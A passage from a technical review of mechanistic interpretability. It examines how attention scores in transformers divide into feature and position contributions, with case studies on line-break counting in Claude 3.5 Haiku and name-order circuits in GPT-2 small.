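$$\cos\theta(i - j) = \cos\theta i\,\cos\theta j + \sin\theta i\,\sin\theta j.$$

A sharp previous-token pattern combines many waves, so it needs many products. The same is true of a GPT-2 head that uses the helix, because its score is also a cosine of the offset. Larger units avoid this problem. Jermyn and colleagues turned to features with several dimensions on each side, and Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for interpretable low-rank subspaces of the joint query–key space, which can contain more than one direction.

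*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention layer with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace 12 original ones, with 64 active at each token. Each head reads and writes along a single direction, so the information it carries is as simple as a dictionary feature. Many heads have recognisable functions, such as responding when the previous token is "can" or "could".

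The query–key side is much more complicated. Performance dropped sharply when He and colleagues gave Lorsa fewer query and key dimensions than the original heads, so they kept all 64 dimensions and had groups of 64 Lorsa heads share query and key weights. For rotary models, they apply the model's own rotation to Lorsa's queries and keys. Position may partly explain why Lorsa needs so many dimensions, because fewer coordinates leave fewer frequencies, and offsets 1 and 7 are hard to tell apart using a single fast pair. But matching many different tokens also takes many dimensions, and He and colleagues suggest that induction may require this.

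A Lorsa head's attention pattern therefore still needs explaining. It may also differ from the pattern in the original model, because He and colleagues train Lorsa only to reproduce the layer's output. In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3% of the output's variance unexplained when its query and key weights were trained from random values, and 12.4% when they were fixed at the original model's weights. The trained weights fit the output slightly better than the original ones, which is a reason for caution in using them to explain where the original heads attend.

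To find which features influence a pattern, He and colleagues remove a feature from the query or key side and measure how much the attention weights change. Unlike a list of pairs, this measure includes a feature's interaction with the constants. But removing features one at a time can't measure the constant–constant term, because that term involves no feature.

OpenMOSS, the group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the main query–key contributors for each Lorsa unit, both as pairs and as "marginal" contributions, presumably a feature's total over all its partners. If these totals included the constants, the features' totals in the one-frequency example would be 1.14 on the query side and 0.68 on the key side. The largest contribution is 4.00, from the constants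 together, and it would still need its own entry.

### Attributions that show position

The simplest improvement for a rotary model is to report each term as a function of offset instead of a single number. The weights and feature activations determine the whole curve, so computing it takes little extra work. A nearly flat curve means the head matches content at any distance, while a sharp peak means the match depends on distance. In the one-frequency example, the curve for the constants would peak at offset 1 and the curve for the feature pair at offset 0.

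These curves assume that a token's features would stay the same at another distance. In a real text they might change, because earlier heads would have attended to a different context. The curves also treat any position information in the features as content. They are of no use for GPT-2, because the interaction between two given features doesn't depend on the offset. The nearest equivalent is to add all the position–position terms for each pair of positions and average the sums by offset, which discards any dependence on absolute position.

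The placement of the rotation affects how such a calculation divides the score. Franco and colleagues, who split scores by the singular directions of a head's query–key matrix, put the rotation into the token vectors so that they need only one matrix per head. The total score stays exact, but its parts can depend on absolute position. Take a head with one frequency whose singular directions coincide with its two coordinate axes, and let a token with query and key $(1, 0)$ attend to itself. At position $i$, the two directions contribute $\cos^2 i$ and $\sin^2 i$. The score is always 1, but the first direction contributes all of it at position 0 and almost none at position 11. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) avoids this problem by using matrices that depend on the offset, but this requires more than one matrix per head.

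Franco and colleagues found that a short description fitted 63% of the signals they traced in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Parts of a signal that change with absolute position would be harder to describe, so rotation may have contributed to the lower figures for the rotary models. But the models also differ in size and training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rotation.

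Constant components should have their own entries in the list, for the query, the key and their interaction. If a head's score comes mostly from these entries, its pattern isn't due to anything particular about the two tokens. But the boundary between constants and features is partly a matter of choice, because a feature that is equally active on every token acts like a bias. If the query feature in the example were like this, counting it as part of the constant query would raise the constant–constant share of the 3.49 from 1.84 to 2.30. A consistent rule is to move each feature's mean activation into the constant and report only deviations from it. Even with this rule, the entries don't show where in the model the constants originate.

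An explanation of attention also has to compare keys, because only the differences between scores matter. Each difference has an exact meaning:

$$\log\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ij'}} = s_{ij} - s_{ij'}.$$

A lead of 3.49 therefore means about 33 times as much attention. Subtracting the scores also removes whatever the two keys have in common. In GPT-2, this eliminates the constant–constant and feature–constant terms, while in a rotary model it leaves only their position-dependent part. The result depends on which keys are compared. The feature pair in the example raises the previous token's score relative to the token at offset 2 but lowers it relative to the current token, so comparing against only one other key can be misleading.

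Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method provides the terms for every key, including negative terms, but a researcher has to inspect them by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere. Franco and colleagues automate the comparison. They rank contributions by their effect on the attention weight after softmax, which depends on every key, then remove the highest-ranked ones until the weight falls below a threshold. On a name-prediction task in Gemma 2 2B, their graphs have 87 nodes on average, compared with 688 for Franco and Crovella's earlier method. The graphs are smaller partly because the newer method also defines the contributions more precisely. Because it attributes attention to the outputs of earlier components, it does not separate a part that all tokens share from the rest of each component's output.

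A researcher can directly test whether position caused the attention, which none of these calculations does, by changing the positions and keeping the text fixed. In a rotary model, one way to do this inside a single head is to skip a number when computing its rotations, so that the tokens count as 0, 1, 2, 4, 5. The token after the gap is then at offset 2 from its predecessor. In the one-frequency example, the predecessor's weight would fall from 0.827 to 0.145, and the current token would get most of the attention. If a head matched content regardless of distance, its attention would hardly change. Renumbering the whole text to start at 100 is a useful control because it should leave the attention unchanged.

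This intervention isolates the effect of the rotation because it leaves the residual stream entering the head unchanged. For the same reason, it can't separate content from position information that has leaked into the stream. The effect on the model's prediction can also understate the head's importance. When Kamath and colleagues altered the features that heads read, they had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads to change the output. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the other heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when their attention isn't frozen.

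In GPT-2, such a clean test is possible only in the first layer, where a researcher can change the position vectors that one head reads. Deeper in the model, position is no longer a separate term, and changing the position vectors at the input also affects values, MLPs and every later layer. Shifting all the positions by ten is still informative. If a previous-token head keeps its pattern while different position features become active, the explanation has to be a relation that holds between many pairs of features, rather than one particular pair such as the features for positions 41 and 40.

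Another commenter on Wynroe and Sharkey's post proposed using such shifts in training. The model would process each text twice with different starting positions, and the dictionary would have to predict the queries and keys of one run from those of the other. This would force it to discard absolute position, and the relative position that the heads need would then be stored in the table of feature pairs. In a rotary model, the two runs would have identical residual streams, so this training could not remove the position information that comes from the causal mask and the first token. Removing that would require varying the amount of text before a passage, which also changes the content.

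## Counting and ordering circuits

Many predictions depend on positional information that no encoding supplies, such as the number of characters since the last line break or which of two names came first. A model has to compute this information from the text and store it in the residual stream, as Gemma seems to do with a token's position in its sentence. If a head then uses a stored quantity to decide where to attend, query–key attribution should be able to identify that quantity as a feature, whether the position encoding is learned or rotary.

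### Deciding where to break a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to the correct line breaks at every width.

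In the main example, the line limit is 50 characters. The current line has 42 after the word "called", and the next word, "aluminum", would add ten with its space and full stop. It doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break. The model isn't given the lengths of tokens, so it has to compute the number of characters in the current line, the width of earlier lines and the length of a word it hasn't yet written.

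Gurnee and colleagues looked for the character count inside the model using a crosscoder with ten million features. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that describes several layers with one set of features. They averaged each feature's activation at every character count and found ten features in layers 1 and 2 that varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as roughly 35 to 55 characters for one feature and 45 to 65 for another. The ranges widen as the count grows, and for most counts, two features are active at once.

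They also averaged the residual stream at each of the 150 counts. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variance. A reconstruction from the ten features alone follows the curve closely, with slight kinks at the features' directions. It represents counts between two features as a mixture of both. The ten features and the curve are therefore two descriptions of the same thing, much as the position features at GPT-2's input divide up a helix.

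A linear probe can also predict the count from the stream after layer 1, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Such a probe works if the curve rises steadily along just one direction, so this result doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line. Likewise, the steady slope of each dense position feature in Gemma could be a curve projected onto one direction.

Participants in the discussion of GPT-2's helix had suspected that a straight line would give poor resolution. It would, because after normalisation its points span at most 180 degrees, which leaves about 1.2 degrees between neighbouring counts.

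Chughtai and Lau expected larger dictionaries to divide GPT-2's position vectors into more features. Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku only partly supports this. Crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges. Some features did split, but by line width. Three covered the same 20 to 45 characters, one on lines of any width, one mainly on wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line.

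### Changing the count without moving the tokens

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by removing the curve's subspace from one early layer. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break.

They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example directly. With $\mu_c$ the average activation at count $c$, they replaced the activation $a$ by

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

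They did this at three neighbouring early layers for the last token, and gave the token before it a count six characters lower. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Since no token moved, the prediction must depend on the stored count and not just on the tokens' positions in the text.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Newline tokens have their own features for the width of the line they end. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current character count. A boundary head attends to the newline when the width $k$ exceeds the count $i$ by a small number of characters $\varepsilon$.

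The mechanism resembles the way a head could shift GPT-2's helix by one token. Suppose the count and the width each go round several circles at once, at angles $m\omega i$ and $m\omega k$ for $m = 1, 2, 3$. The head's query and key matrices can rotate each circle by a fixed angle, giving the score

$$s(i, k) = \sum_{m} A_m \cos\big(m\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

This peaks at $k = i + \varepsilon$ whatever the line width. If the slowest circle takes 150 characters to complete, then with that circle alone, a width five characters from the peak scores only 2% below the maximum. With three circles of equal amplitude, which fill six dimensions, it scores 10% below. The formula is an idealisation, because the real curve is not closed and stretches at high counts. But waves of this kind explain at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the best choice of directions.

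If the model stored each quantity along a single direction, the score would be a product of the two numbers, so it would rise steadily with both and would not peak where they match.

The first of the three boundary heads that Gurnee and colleagues show gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so it can't distinguish all the relevant values alone. The other two have a different $\varepsilon$ and their outputs vary most in other ranges, so the sum of all three outputs can. Later features combine this sum with the length of the likely next word. The two quantities occupy nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

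Feature-level attribution worked well here. The attribution graph contained features for the current character count, the previous line's width and the distance from the limit. Gurnee and colleagues applied query–key attribution to the boundary heads, which compare the current count with the previous line's width. The top query feature was for a count of 35 to 50 characters, and the top key feature was for a previous line of 40 to 60.

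The pair alone doesn't reveal the general rule. Both ranges are wide, and a different line width would involve a different pair. Gurnee and colleagues needed the geometry to see that all the pairs follow from one rotation. They call the extra pieces in the feature description a "complexity tax", but say they probably would not have found the geometry without the features, because their early probes targeted the wrong quantities.

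### Counting from the last newline

The count is harder to attribute where it is first computed. Several first-layer heads attend to the last newline for a certain number of tokens, then spread their attention over recent tokens. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. While it attends to the newline, it writes an estimate of the count for the start of a line, based on an average of about four characters per token. Afterwards, it writes a higher estimate. It also adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

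Five first-layer heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Each first-layer head writes almost along a single line, as in the BOS-weight example, and only their sum is curved.

The newline serves as the BOS here, but the causal mask can't restart the count on every line, because at the tenth newline the nine earlier ones and all the text between them are still visible. To attend mostly to the latest newline and then stop after four tokens, a first-layer head needs information about offsets. This must come from the position encoding, since no earlier layer could have computed it.

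The heads also rely on content to find their landmark. Gurnee and colleagues found that some of them attend to the string "@@", which marks a new starting point in listings of code changes. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt shifted these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. The researchers inserted 180 two-character strings in total. Most had only a moderate effect, and those with large effects were mostly related to code.

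Gurnee and colleagues don't state which position encoding Claude 3.5 Haiku uses, so this case can't be classed as learned or rotary. Either encoding could supply the offsets the counting heads need. The analysis of the boundary heads multiplies their query and key matrices without a rotation in between. For a rotary model, this would be accurate only if the heads relied on pairs of coordinates that rotate very little over the length of a line.

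Rotary models can at least predict line breaks in fixed-width text. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found this skill among the 400 most prominent in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. They also provide attribution graphs for a line-breaking prompt in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, but analyse only Claude in detail. Whether the rotary models store the count on a similar curve therefore remains to be shown.

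### Which name came first

The second case comes from GPT-2 small, whose position encoding is known. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the name that occurs only once. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit, its score before the final softmax, was 3.56 higher on average, a difference that makes it about 35 times as likely.

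The main steps are as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John". Others attend to the token after it, "went", to which previous-token heads have copied information about "John".
2. At the final "to", a group called S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads wrote there.
3. Name-mover heads at the same final token read this information in their queries. They attend to "Mary" more than to "John" and copy the name they attend to into the prediction.

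The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or from the position where it first appeared. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the two names in the first clause, for example, reverses the position signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. The table shows the resulting difference between the logits of the correct name and the repeated one.

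| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone lowers the difference by 4.6 on average, and "John" becomes the model's more likely prediction. Reversing the name signal alone lowers it by 2.0 on average, which does not change the prediction to "John".

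The position signal comes from the heads in the first step. When Wang and colleagues changed only the position signal in those heads' outputs, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they changed the S-inhibition heads directly. When they used outputs from a sentence with different names in the same places, it fell less than 8% as much.

Wang and colleagues think the signal mostly represents the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than an absolute position, though they say they don't have a complete answer. They took S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which moved all the names later by the same amount. The logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before the change.

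Name order would explain this evidence as well as distance does. Swapping "Mary" and "John" changes both the order of the names and the distance between the two occurrences of "John", and lengthening the opening changes neither. Adding words between the first clause and the second "John" would distinguish the two explanations, because it changes the distance but not the order.

### Supervised features for name order

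Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, treated the signal as order. They built a supervised dictionary, whose features the researchers define in advance, for the same task in GPT-2 small. It describes each activation with three features, one for the single name (IO), one for the repeated name (S) and one for which of them comes first (Pos):

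$$a \approx \bar a + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation over all prompts. The vector for "single name first" is the average over prompts with that order, minus $\bar a$, and the name vectors are computed the same way. The vectors come from 20,000 prompts, with 216 possible names. To change the order in an activation, a researcher subtracts one order vector and adds the other.

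Makelov and colleagues use three sentence templates in which the names are always at the same token positions, so order, distance and absolute position all change together. But they report that their results also hold with templates like those of Wang and colleagues, in which the distance varies. This somewhat favours order over distance as the explanation, since the dictionary has only one vector for each order.

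Makelov and colleagues used these features to expand the name movers' query–key scores into interactions between features. For head 10.0, most interactions were close to zero. Three kinds stood out: the repeated name with itself, the single name with itself, and order with order. The head suppresses attention to both names, so it effectively relies on order to choose between them. The other two main name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, did not suppress attention to the single name.

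This is close to the ideal result for query–key attribution, because one small block of pairs explains why the head prefers one token to another. But the test is favourable, because the researchers chose the attributes using what Wang and colleagues had already found. The "order" vector also picks up anything else that differs between the two kinds of sentence.

### Ordinary autoencoders on the same task

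An SAE has to find such features without supervision. Makelov and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on the same heads. To test them, they removed one feature and added another, then checked whether the model made the same prediction as it did with the real activation from the altered sentence.

Basic SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, even when trained only on sentences from the task. Two newer types were competitive with the supervised dictionary. The better of the two keeps only the most active features, here three per activation, the same number as in the supervised dictionary. Basic SAEs trained on general web text did worst. Although they had 8,192 features for each part of an attention head and were trained on 250 million activations, changing as many as 32 features sometimes failed to have the intended effect.

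The SAEs also split name order unhelpfully, often using ten or more features in the queries of head 10.0 for an attribute with only two values. Each feature was active on a small group of sentences with the same order, and the groups had no clear meaning. SAEs trained from different random starting points, or on different data, produced groups more similar than expected by chance, so the splitting isn't just overfitting.

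Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data from two overlapping clouds of points in 100 dimensions. An SAE with 1,000 partly random features achieved a lower training loss than the natural description, one feature per cloud, at every sparsity penalty tested. The training objective itself can therefore favour splitting a two-valued attribute.

This kind of split can cause a search to miss a stored position. Makelov and colleagues label features by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and count a label as clear above 0.8. Suppose ten features are each active on a tenth of the sentences in which "Mary" comes first, and on no other sentences. Each has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.1, so its F1 score is 0.18. A feature that is active on every sentence would score 0.67, despite containing no information about order. In a list of query–key pairs,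 a split on both the query and key sides would also turn one order–order interaction into a hundred small ones.

The SAEs trained on web text found many clear features for the task, including some for order. These appear in the outputs of the induction and S-inhibition heads and in the queries and keys of the name movers. Among the heads that attend to the first "John", those in the first layer had almost only name features, while head 3.0 also had position features. Wang and colleagues had proposed that such heads copy the position of the earlier name, but did not check whether they copy anything from the position vectors. The SAE results suggest that this proposal may be wrong for the first-layer heads, though an SAE can miss a weak signal.

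### Name order without position vectors

A rotary model has no position vectors to copy, but it could compute order and store the result. Suppose a head at each name attends to earlier names, or to BOS if there are none. It would attend to BOS at "Mary" and to "Mary" at "John", so its output would distinguish the first name from the second. The causal mask creates this difference by preventing attention from "Mary" to "John". Later heads could copy this output like any other content, and name movers could match it against their keys.

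This construction shows that a rotary model could represent name order as a feature, but it doesn't show that trained rotary models do. Both studies of the task used GPT-2 small. Repeating in a rotary model the experiment that reverses the position signal would show whether that model has such a signal. If it does, the supervised dictionary could then be used to look for order–order pairs in the model's attention scores.

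### Stored positions and fixed offsets

The two circuits combine attention that depends on stored quantities with attention that depends on offsets. Query–key attribution treats them differently, even within one circuit:

| Attention step | What decides the attention | What feature pairs can name |
|---|---|---|
| Counting heads to the last newline | the newline and the number of tokens since it | the newline; the distance only if the stream contains token positions |
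| Boundary heads to a newline | stored count and stored width | both quantities |
| Previous-token heads to the token before | mainly offset 1 | at most position features in GPT-2; usually not the offset in a rotary model |
| Induction heads to "went" | a copied name that matches "John" | the matching name |
| Name movers to "Mary" | stored order and names | order and names |

A stored count can be a feature on the query or key side because it is a property of a single token's vector. In a rotary model, the offset between two tokens need not be in either token's features, because it is a property of the pair.

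The stored quantities also depend on the offset steps. The count begins with heads that stop attending to the newline after a fixed number of tokens, and part of the name-order signal begins with heads 2.2 and 4.11, which are known previous-token heads in GPT-2. Identifying a stored quantity therefore doesn't explain the attention that produced it.

A researcher could tell these kinds of attention apart in a rotary model by changing the stored quantity, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count, or by renumbering the positions used in a head's rotations. A boundary head should respond mainly to a changed count. A first-layer counting head should respond to the renumbering, but it can't respond to a changed count because the residual stream doesn't yet contain one when the head runs.
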